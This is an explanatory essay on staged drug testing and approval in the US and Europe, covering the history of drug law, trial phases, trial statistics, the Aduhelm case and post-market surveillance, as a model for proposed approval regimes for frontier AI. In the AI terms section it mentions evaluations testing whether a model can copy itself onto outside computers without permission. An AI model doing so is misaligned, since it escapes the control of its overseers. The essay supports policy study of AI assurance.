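# Staged testing and approval in food and drug regulation as a model for AI assurance

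## What is an approval regime, and why is one proposed for AI?

An approval regime prohibits the sale of a product until a public authority has examined the results of required tests and given permission. Medicines are the best-known case. In the United States, a company must test a new drug in a series of trials and submit the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. The European Medicines Agency and dozens of other regulators work in much the same way. Since 2023, a number of scientists, company heads and officials have proposed a similar regime for the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, usually calling it "an FDA for AI".

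The wider aim is assurance, meaning evidence and procedures that give people other than the maker good reason to believe a product is safe and works. Few patients could interpret a toxicology report, so someone has to do it for them. Approval is the strictest of several ways to provide this assurance.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation by two powers. The regulator can require a firm to run tests, and it can forbid the next step, such as release, if the results do not satisfy it. A regime with only one of these powers is weaker. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for instance, required developers of certain large models to report test results to the government, but they could release a model whatever the results were. A regulator that can refuse permission but has no test data must decide without that evidence. When a regulator has both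 powers, firms test more than they otherwise would, because its standard is usually higher than their own. Most of the system's expense comes from those experiments, and little from the agency's decision.

### Who has to prove what

"Burden of proof" here means both who must provide the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For a new technology, the second matters at least as much, because evidence about new products tends to be limited. The table lists the usual controls from weakest to strongest.

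| Control | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | An injured person must show that the product caused the injury and that the law holds the maker responsible | The maker pays nothing and goes on selling |
| Disclosure | The maker must state contents or known risks truthfully; the government must show that a statement is false | The product stays on sale and the buyer decides |
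| Self-certification | The maker must check its product against a standard and declare that it passes | The maker judges whether its own evidence is good enough |
| Outside audit | The maker must satisfy an examiner from outside the company | The examiner withholds its endorsement; the law may or may not then stop the sale |
| Government approval | The maker must satisfy a public authority before sale | The product stays off the market |

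Approval, in the last row, is the only arrangement under which not knowing whether a product is safe reliably counts against the seller. That makes approval attractive, but it also means that a useful product stays off the market, along with the dangerous ones, if nobody has tested it properly yet.

Carpenter and Ezell point out that in many industries, approval exists alongside other forms of regulation, such as liability and professional duties. An approved drug still carries a label, inspectors still visit the factory, and patients can still sue. Some laws also don't fit neatly into one category. The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment (a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements) before high-risk uses of AI, and either the maker or an outside body may carry it out, depending on the product. American state laws on the most advanced AI are further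 from an approval regime. Those in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### How American drug law climbed the ladder

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 was a labelling law. Government chemists could seize misbranded or adulterated goods and prosecute the sellers, but sellers did not need permission in advance. According to the FDA's *Part I*, makers had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients on the label, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. Makers could still use these ingredients, as the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy (AIHP) notes.

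The act was weak even as a labelling law. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity, but not false promises of a cure. Congress responded a year later by banning false therapeutic claims, but only if the seller intended to defraud. The government therefore had to prove intent, and it lost several cases against egregious products. Banbar, a worthless "cure" for diabetes, was still legal in the 1930s, and officials put it in an exhibition of such products that a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors", as the FDA's *Part II* relates.

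A medicine for sore throats finally moved Congress to act. Ballentine (1981) tells the story in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. Doctors had safely prescribed sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as a tablet or powder for some time. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid, and the firm's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the firm then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide".

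Elixir Sulfanilamide contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison, and killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have exposed the danger, but the law did not require any, and selling a toxic drug was not in itself illegal. The FDA could seize the stock only because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and this one contained no alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no case. Nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, using sales slips and doctors' incomplete records, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The firm's owner regretted the deaths but said he felt no responsibility. He later pleaded guilty to adulteration and misbranding, in a case recorded in the FDA's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, and was fined $9,300.

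The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in June 1938. It shifted the burden of evidence to manufacturers, who now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under the 1938 rules, as Clarke explains in *50 Years Ago*, a company could begin selling 60 days after filing its application if the agency had not objected, so *Part II* slightly overstates the requirement when it describes it as pre-market approval. The change was still large. *Elixirs, diluents*, a journal article on the poisonings, describes an agency that had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs and now increasingly oversaw the evaluation of new ones.

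The last step followed a disaster that happened mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the FDA, received the application for Kevadon, a brand of the sedative thalidomide. Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug, and doctors widely prescribed it for morning sickness. Kelsey judged the company's data incomplete and refused to approve the drug, despite growing pressure from the company. In 1961, reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe were born with missing or shortened limbs.

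After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, whose best-known new requirement was proof that drugs *work*. This was odd because thalidomide was a failure of safety, and Kelsey, a stubborn reviewer, had used the existing safety law to keep it off the American market. The explanation is largely political. Senator Estes Kefauver had been calling for stricter drug laws for two years to little effect, and the newspaper coverage of Kelsey gave his bill the public support it had lacked.

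Under the new law, a manufacturer had to supply evidence of both safety and effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts (the next section covers these trials). It also had to keep records of adverse events, meaning harmful occurrences after use of a drug, and report them promptly. The FDA had 180 days to evaluate an application, and a drug could no longer go on sale unless the agency approved it. The standard also applied to drugs the agency had already cleared. According to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, the agency in 1966 commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs that it had cleared on safety alone since 1938. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that commercial success alone was not substantial evidence that a drug was safe and effective.

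The AI Now Institute, a research group that has studied the FDA as a possible model for AI policy, presents this as a history of public scandals, in which the government first regulated what makers claimed about drugs and later the drugs themselves. That is broadly right, though the scandals explain when the laws passed better than what they contained. Reformers had their proposals ready before the scandals. A bill to replace the 1906 act had been in Congress since 1933, and Kefauver's ideas also came before the news about thalidomide.

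### A few terms from AI

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on data. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models are usually expensive to develop, usable for harmful as well as useful purposes, and risky for whole systems or societies as well as for individual users.

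An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can copy itself onto outside computers without permission. *Deployment* means offering a model to the public or using it inside a company. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, generally on a smaller body of data, to change how it behaves. The developer can do this, and often customers can too. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A drug company knows roughly what is in a bottle after it leaves the warehouse, but the developer of an open-weight model does not know how later users have changed it.

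### The calls for an FDA for AI

The phrase caught on largely because of a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senators and witnesses discussed nearly every level of oversight. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether people harmed by an AI tool could sue its maker. Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested scorecards and the equivalent of nutrition labels. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted companies to assess the impact of their higher-risk systems and attest that they had done so. She also wanted rules for particular uses of AI, without a new agency.

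Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness to name two or three reforms. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience, began with "a safety review like we use with the FDA prior to widespread deployment". He argued that if a company plans to introduce something to 100 million people, someone should examine it first. He also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. Later in the hearing, he said that a developer seeking a licence should have to explain why the benefits outweigh the harms and make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. Qualified outside scientists would review the safety case.

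Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, and independent auditors would check the results. Altman did not mention the FDA in that answer; Marcus made that comparison. But Altman's proposal fits Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation, because it combines required tests with a licence that the state can refuse. Altman told another senator that he had future, more general systems in mind and did not think the models of 2023 needed such a scheme.

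Altman did not hold that position for long. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reported that, when asked about winning a global AI race before a different Senate committee in May 2025, he said that requiring government approval of models in advance would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was calling the Trump administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). This was a more favourable view of government review, but he was praising a voluntary process, not calling for licensing.

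The comparison with drugs had reached the White House by 6 May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order on new models that might create security vulnerabilities. He said the models would be released after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026; Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Hassett's concern was narrower than Marcus's. The administration was worried about hacking, specifically what models like Anthropic's Mythos might do to business and government networks.

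CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes resistance to the idea from the technology industry and other parts of the White House. The order President Trump signed on 2 June set up voluntary vetting for national security risks for up to a month before release. Even so, a July commentary from the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government might have created an FDA for AI in practice, with obscure standards that outsiders could not check.

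Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose early work helped make modern AI possible, is among the latest to ask for an actual approval regime for AI. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reported his call for an FDA-style system in October. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gave his reasoning in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Hinton argued that a company cannot simply invent a drug and sell it. It has to convince the FDA, at a cost of something like a billion dollars, and he thought AI developers should face at least that much. He was concerned about speed because people already use AI to improve AI, and he said his guess was that matters might become much worse within a year or two.

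So three people who cite the same agency as a model have different dangers in mind: unreliable products used by millions, break-ins to computer networks, and systems that help build their own successors. A test for one danger would provide little evidence about the others. Opponents dispute the comparison with drugs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and has a specific use, while AI models often come and go in 10 to 15 months and have countless uses.

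Carpenter and Ezell, who are not hostile to an approval regime for AI, complain that the debate has relied mostly on vague metaphors. They argue that drug approval works as it does because the regulator can identify the molecule, knows which firm is developing it, can see that trials are taking place, and has a fair idea of where to look for problems, commonly in the liver. With a frontier model, it is hard even to say what the regulated product is.

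## How does a new drug get from the laboratory to the pharmacy?

Before the FDA can approve a new drug, it must be tested in the laboratory and in animals, then in three phases of human trials. Each step exposes more people, and the company may continue only if the previous step went well enough. The human trials take most of the time. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), the median length of clinical development reached 10 years in 2025.

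### Before the first human dose

Laboratory work shows what a compound does to cells. Animal studies, usually in a rodent and one other species, show which organs it damages and at what dose. Toxicologists use the results to choose a first human dose well below any that harmed the animals. Such tests are good at detecting plain poisons like the one in Elixir Sulfanilamide.

They are much worse at predicting whether a drug will help. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, found that only 20% led to human trials. Of 83 drugs that reached human trials and whose outcomes the reviewers could trace, three won approval as new drugs for the use in question, and four more did so with caveats. Acute injury is a hard field for drug development, so the average for all drugs is probably better.

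Animal tests can also miss a danger. In March 2006, six healthy men in a London hospital received a first dose of an antibody called TGN1412. The dose was about 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six men were critically ill within a day, though they survived. Staff had dosed them minutes apart, so the first man's reaction came too late to protect the others. Researchers now usually stagger the first doses of a drug like this.

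### Permission to begin

Before testing a drug in humans, the company files an Investigational New Drug application (IND). According to FDA's *Step 3*, it contains the animal results, manufacturing details, the plan for each proposed study and any earlier data from humans. The agency then has 30 days to object. If it does not, the trial may start without explicit approval, just as sales could under the 1938 act.

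The FDA can object to a trial by imposing a clinical hold, for example because the risk to participants is unreasonable, the investigators are unqualified or the information for volunteers is misleading, but holds are rare. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), the agency's main concern in every phase is the safety and rights of participants, and in Phases II and III it also looks at the quality of the science. This makes sense because poor design in Phase I mostly wastes the company's money, while in Phase III it could put a useless drug on the market.

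An ethics board, which Americans call an institutional review board, must also approve the trial. It has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The board reads the study plan and the consent form, judges whether the risks are reasonable, and can refuse the trial or halt it later. A trial at dozens of hospitals may need approval from many boards. The FDA wants a single board to cover industry trials at several sites, but BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) notes that this would require formal rulemaking.

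Starting human testing sooner is a priority for the current administration. In September 2026, the FDA launched a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions for this purpose (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The agency estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by not preparing manufacturing data that a first trial does not need (FDA, 2026, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*).

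In the European Union, a company that wants to run a trial applies to the national authorities and ethics committees of the countries where the trial will take place. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has no part in this step.

### The three phases

Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people, according to *Phases of an investigation* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules. Most are healthy volunteers, although cancer drugs are tested in cancer patients from the start. Researchers raise the dose in steps to find out how much the body tolerates, how it absorbs and clears the drug, and which side effects appear first. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit, so researchers protect them mainly by keeping the group small and watching them closely.

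In Phase II, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug for several months to two years. Researchers look for early signs that it works, compare doses and record the common short-term side effects. These trials are generally too small to determine whether the drug is beneficial.

In Phase III, the company tries to settle whether the drug works by testing it in 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. The FDA bases its approval decision mainly on the results, so the large controlled trials in this phase are called *pivotal* trials. They expose far more people to the drug than Phase II did, but by then there is some evidence in its favour.

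A trial can be halted while it is running. The company must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, and the agency can then impose a hold. Many large trials also have an independent monitoring committee, which sees the results as they accumulate, while the company and the doctors do not. The committee may recommend stopping because the drug is doing harm, because it works so well that withholding it from the comparison group would be wrong, or because the trial no longer has a realistic chance of success.

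### What a trial with no bad events can rule out

Suppose *n* patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure. The drug could still cause it, but rarely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* patients avoid it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest compatible rate is about 3/*n*.

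If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, that rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. In a typical controlled trial of 3,000 patients, only half take the drug, so the limit is roughly 1 in 500.

A drug that kills 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of causing no deaths among 3,000 users. If a million people then take it, it will kill about 100 of them. Detecting an increase in events that also happen without the drug, such as heart attacks in elderly patients, takes even more patients, because researchers have to compare the rates in two groups. Monitoring therefore has to continue after a drug goes on sale.

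### How many drugs get through

The FDA's *Step 3* gives the share of drugs that move on from each phase, but without a date or a source. In 2021 the trade group BIO and its partners published better-documented figures, based on thousands of development programmes from 2011 to 2020.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Harm rate ruled out if nobody is affected* | Share moving on, FDA | Share moving on, BIO |
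|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20–80 | above 1 in 27 | 70% | 52% |
| II | up to several hundred | above 1 in 100 | 33% | 29% |
| III | 300–3,000 | above 1 in 1,000 | 25–30% | 58% |

*For 80, 300 and 3,000 people, if all of them take the drug.

BIO's figures show that of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 52 reach Phase II, 15 reach Phase III and 9 reach the regulator, which approves 8. The FDA's percentages give a similar total, 6 or 7, but with a much larger share of the failures in Phase III. BIO's figures are probably more reliable for that phase.

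More recent sources give totals without a full breakdown. IQVIA (2026) reports that success rates across the industry are holding steady, while Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* cites an analysis that puts overall success at around 5% in recent years. IQVIA also found that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period. This is encouraging, but passing Phase I is only weak evidence that a drug works.

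Companies drop some drugs for business reasons, not because the drugs failed a test. Xtalks cites another analysis, which found that the number of Phase II and III trials that companies ended early roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, and that more of them ended for business reasons.

### Defences against self-deception

Patients often get better without treatment, or feel better because they expect to, and doctors who believe in a drug tend to see improvement. The standard design of a pivotal trial addresses each of these problems separately.

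*Randomisation* means that chance decides who gets the new drug and who gets the comparison, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to their healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. Chance tends to balance the groups, even for traits nobody has thought to measure. Comparing patients with records of past patients lacks this protection, and the FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance to companies, warns that such comparisons often have a high potential for bias. The agency may still accept one if the course of the disease is well known and the effect is too large for bias to explain.

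*Blinding* means that patients and doctors do not know which treatment each patient is getting. It can fail without anyone cheating. The draft gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes, testing a drug with an effect so noticeable that many of them can guess their group. Patients who know they are on the real drug may try harder.

An *endpoint* is the outcome that researchers choose in advance to judge the trial by. Without one, they can measure many outcomes and report whichever came out well. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking good on each of 20 independent outcomes, it has about a 40% chance of looking good on at least one.

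*Registration* makes the plan public, so that outsiders can see if a trial goes unreported or its endpoint changes. Turner and colleagues (2008) showed the need for it by comparing medical journals with the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant trials, which included failed trials because companies had to submit them. The agency had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. Of the other 36, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

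Since 2007, US law has required companies to register most trials beyond Phase I and generally to post results within a year of completion. Companies do not always comply. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that they took more than a year on average to post results.

In an earlier study from 2015, Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials funded by the US heart institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when registration had become normal, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the quality of the standard care that new treatments had to beat, but such a steep drop suggests that freedom to choose the outcome after the trial had made many treatments look better than they were.

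### Two pivotal trials, or one?

The 1962 law required adequate and well-controlled "investigations", and the FDA long took the plural to mean at least two. Requiring a second trial makes it much less likely that a useless drug will pass by luck. By convention, a trial counts as a success if a useless drug would do as well by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. Two independent trials of a useless drug would both succeed with probability 0.025 × 0.025, or once in 1,600 cases.

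How much this matters depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 drugs work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. With one trial each, 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones succeed, so one success in five is false. With two trials each, fewer than one useless drug succeeds, but the number of working drugs that succeed falls to 81. Suppose instead that 500 of the 1,000 work. With one trial each, 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones succeed, so fewer than 3% of the successes are false. The second case is probably closer to the average, since more than half of Phase III drugs go on to an application. For some diseases, such as Alzheimer's, even the first case may be too optimistic.

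In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally ask for one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad one of its top officials. They argued that the previous two-trial rule dated from a time when companies tested substances without knowing much biology. A second trial can cost 30 to 150 million dollars and take years, and repeating a badly designed trial does not fix its flaws. They kept the right to ask for two trials when a drug's mechanism is vague, its measured effect is short-term or indirect, or the first trial has a flaw.

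The change is smaller than it sounds because Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and single trials already supported most cancer approvals. Kaplan found that from 2017 approvals most commonly relied on one study. European guidance has also accepted a single pivotal trial since 2001 if its results are exceptionally compelling.

The draft guidance the FDA issued in June is more careful than the article. It calls for either strong confirmatory evidence, generally from related controlled trials, or a single "highly persuasive" trial with a meaningful endpoint, consistent results and little missing data. Where there is little prior reason to think a drug works, the agency may want a stricter threshold than 2.5%, in line with the arithmetic above. For serious diseases without good treatments, it may accept a looser one. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *FDA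 Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) argues that the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

Two objections seem strong. The first is that dropping a trial can halve the number of patients who take the drug before approval, and so double the rate of harm that may go undetected. An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* made a related point that so many people will take a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol that even one large trial may not show all its benefits and risks. The draft partly answers this objection, since the FDA may still require a larger, longer or additional trial for safety. The second objection is that two identical trials can share a flaw, but this is a reason to vary the second trial and only a weak reason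 to drop it. The draft itself recommends two *different* trials as more persuasive.

Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials also had concerns about how the policy came about. The policy is not yet settled. In August the guidance was still a draft marked "not for implementation", with comments due by 22 September. Makary and Prasad had both left their posts by June, and around 1 December the administration named another temporary head of the agency, according to ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026).

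### The application and the label

If the trials succeed, the company sends the FDA a marketing application with the full results. The agency's statisticians rerun the main analyses themselves using data on individual patients, which is unusual among regulators. Physicians on the review team judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks. All drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" in drug law means safe enough for a particular use, given what the drug does for the patient. Pharmacologists and chemists review the rest of the application. Inspectors may visit the factory to check whether it can make the product consistently, and some of the hospitals to check whether the trial records are genuine.

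The FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside experts for difficult cases. The committee meets in public and often votes, but the FDA does not have to follow its advice. The FDA then either approves the drug or sends the company a letter listing what is missing.

The agency approves a drug for a stated use. The label gives that use, the dose and the warnings, and the agency and the company negotiate its wording. The company may not promote the drug for anything else, although doctors may prescribe it for other purposes.

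In Europe, two teams from national regulators lead the assessment of each application to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). They have mostly relied on the company's own analyses, though the agency began piloting the use of patient-level data in 2022. A committee of national experts then recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission makes the legal decision.

### Accelerated approval and the Aduhelm case

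Some endpoints take years to observe, so a trial may use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement such as tumour size or a blood count that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. If researchers have validated the surrogate, as they have with blood pressure, it can support ordinary approval. Under *accelerated approval*, which the FDA set up in 1992 during the AIDS epidemic, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The drug must treat a serious condition, and the company usually has to confirm the benefit in a further trial after sales begin.

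Surrogates can work well. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. National statistics later showed that it reduced deaths. But surrogates can also fail badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such beats lead to sudden death. The drugs suppressed the beats, but in a later large randomised trial of two of them, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

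Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, is the most disputed recent case. It clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. Biogen ran two pivotal trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that neither would succeed. After more data came in, the company announced that one trial had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. Biogen attributed this to fewer patients in the failed trial receiving the full dose for long enough. This was possible, but the company came up with the explanation only after seeing the results.

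The FDA's statistician opposed approving Aduhelm, while its lead medical reviewer was in favour. In November 2020 the agency asked its advisory committee whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, through the accelerated route, because it reduced amyloid. The committee had not voted on that argument, and three of its members resigned. Scans had shown brain swelling or bleeding in about 41% of patients on the high dose, though most of them had no symptoms.

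The EMA's committee reviewed the same trials and recommended refusing approval in December 2021. Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, agreed to pay for the drug only in clinical trials, and few patients took it. Biogen had until 2030 to complete its confirmatory trial but abandoned both the trial and the drug in January 2024. By then Congress had given the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

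Amyloid may have been a better surrogate than the critics thought. Lecanemab, a similar drug, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of about 1,800 patients, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. The benefit was again small, at 0.45 points on the same scale. Because it came from a different drug, it does not show that Aduhelm worked.

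## How are a drug's harms found after it goes on sale?

After approval, regulators learn about a drug's harms mainly from reports of suspected side effects, searches of medical records and further studies. They can then change the label, limit who may take the drug or remove it from sale. The evidence at approval is fairly limited because most pivotal trials enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, as Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues noted in research reported by The Hospitalist.

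By the 3/*n* rule, a trial of 1,000 patients can miss harms rarer than about 1 in 300, and a short trial also misses delayed harms. Doctors gave diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women from the 1940s. It caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters, but nobody linked the cancer to the drug until 1971.

Trials also tend to leave out people who are frail, pregnant or taking several other medicines, so they can miss harms that arise only when drugs are combined. Seldane, a popular antihistamine, was safe for most people. But some antibiotics and antifungal drugs stopped the liver from clearing it, and patients who took one of these with Seldane could develop a fatal heart rhythm disturbance.

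### Reports of suspected reactions

Anyone in the United States can report a suspected side effect to the FDA. Doctors and patients do so voluntarily, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if the reaction is serious and not on the label. Manufacturers also send summaries, quarterly at first and later once a year. Britain set up a similar scheme, the Yellow Card, in 1964 in response to thalidomide and still runs it.

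The FDA's database for drugs took in over two million reports a year, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. In March 2026 the agency began merging it with six others into a single Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA says the old databases together handled about 6 million reports a year, on products from vaccines to tobacco. The new system publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* says it is unclear how anyone will check the credibility of reports published so quickly.

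A report requires only a suspicion, so one alert doctor can start an investigation. But most adverse reactions go unreported; the median estimate was 94% across the 37 studies that Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed in 2006. Reporting works best for harms that are rare without the drug and appear soon after the first dose. A doctor will probably suspect a new medicine if a healthy 30-year-old develops liver failure two weeks after starting it, but probably won't if a 70-year-old smoker taking it has a heart attack.

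### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody can read millions of reports with equal care, so regulators use statistics to pick out unusual combinations of drug and event. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) tested a simple method on the Yellow Card database. The ratio is the share of a drug's reports that include the event, divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that include it. The EMA now uses this ratio in its own system.

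| | Reports naming the event | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Here the ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. If the drug were typical, only about 2 of its 200 reports would name the event. To screen out flukes, Evans and his colleagues also required at least three reports of the event and a statistically significant result.

The database records how many people reported a problem but not how many took the drug, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes the event ten times more likely. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 if 10,000 people took the drug, but 1 in 50,000 if a million did, which may be no higher than the rate among people who take nothing. The true number of cases is also probably higher than 20, because some cases go unreported.

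The ratio also depends on what else people report about the drug. Suppose a news story prompts 800 patients to report a rash. The event now appears in 20 of 1,000 reports instead of 20 of 200, and the ratio falls from 10 to 2, although the drug is as dangerous as before. A high ratio may also be due to the illness rather than the drug, since people who take a diabetes drug already have a higher risk of kidney failure.

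A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Evans and colleagues found 481 signals in reports from 1996 to 1998. On closer examination, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

### Searching medical records

To estimate a risk, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and what happened to similar people who did not. Insurance claims and health records contain much of this information. The FDA searches them through its Sentinel System, which grew out of a 2007 law. Insurers and hospital networks keep their own data in a common format, run the same FDA-supplied program on it, and return the totals. The European Union and Canada have similar networks.

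Analysts can then compare, for example, heart attacks among new users of two rival painkillers. But these patients were not randomly assigned to a drug, and analysts can adjust only for recorded differences between the groups.

So far, such searches have been better at checking suspicions than at raising them. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019. Only 2.9% of them were based on this kind of data, and most of those began as a suspicion from another source. The figure may understate what Sentinel can do now, because much of that period came before it existed. But the FDA has since used Sentinel to look for unexpected harms from three drugs, including the diabetes and weight-loss medicine semaglutide, and found no new ones. In a pilot study of British general practice records, researchers reviewed about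 500 statistical signals and dismissed more than 400 at the first check.

### Studies after approval

The FDA can also require the manufacturer to carry out another study. Of 110 drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that it approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*.

Many of these studies are late. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that about a fifth of the studies dating from 2009 and 2010 approvals had not started five or six years later. These delays are not very surprising, because a company whose drug is already on sale has little to gain from a study that might count against the drug, and patients who can get the drug from a pharmacy have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

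Even a completed study may not show whether a drug causes harm. South Korea has long required companies to monitor patients after approval, and *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 of the resulting studies. None had a comparison group, so they could be used to count adverse events but not to show whether the drug had made any of them more common.

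### Warnings, restrictions and withdrawal

If the FDA concludes that a drug causes a harm, it usually adds a warning to the label. The strongest kind is a *boxed warning*, printed in a black frame at the top. Since 2007 the agency has been able to order label changes, which it previously had to negotiate. Adding a warning is quick and inexpensive, but it protects patients only if doctors act on it.

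The agency can restrict distribution of a dangerous drug that some patients badly need. It did this with thalidomide, which it approved in 1998 for a complication of leprosy. Doctors and pharmacies must enrol in a programme, and women who could become pregnant must take regular pregnancy tests.

The FDA can also withdraw its approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe or ineffective, but the company can insist on a hearing first. In October 2020, the agency's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA made the final decision to withdraw it in April 2023. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately if the drug is an "imminent hazard", but has done so only once, in 1977, with the diabetes drug phenformin. The European Commission can suspend or revoke an authorisation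 on the EMA's advice.

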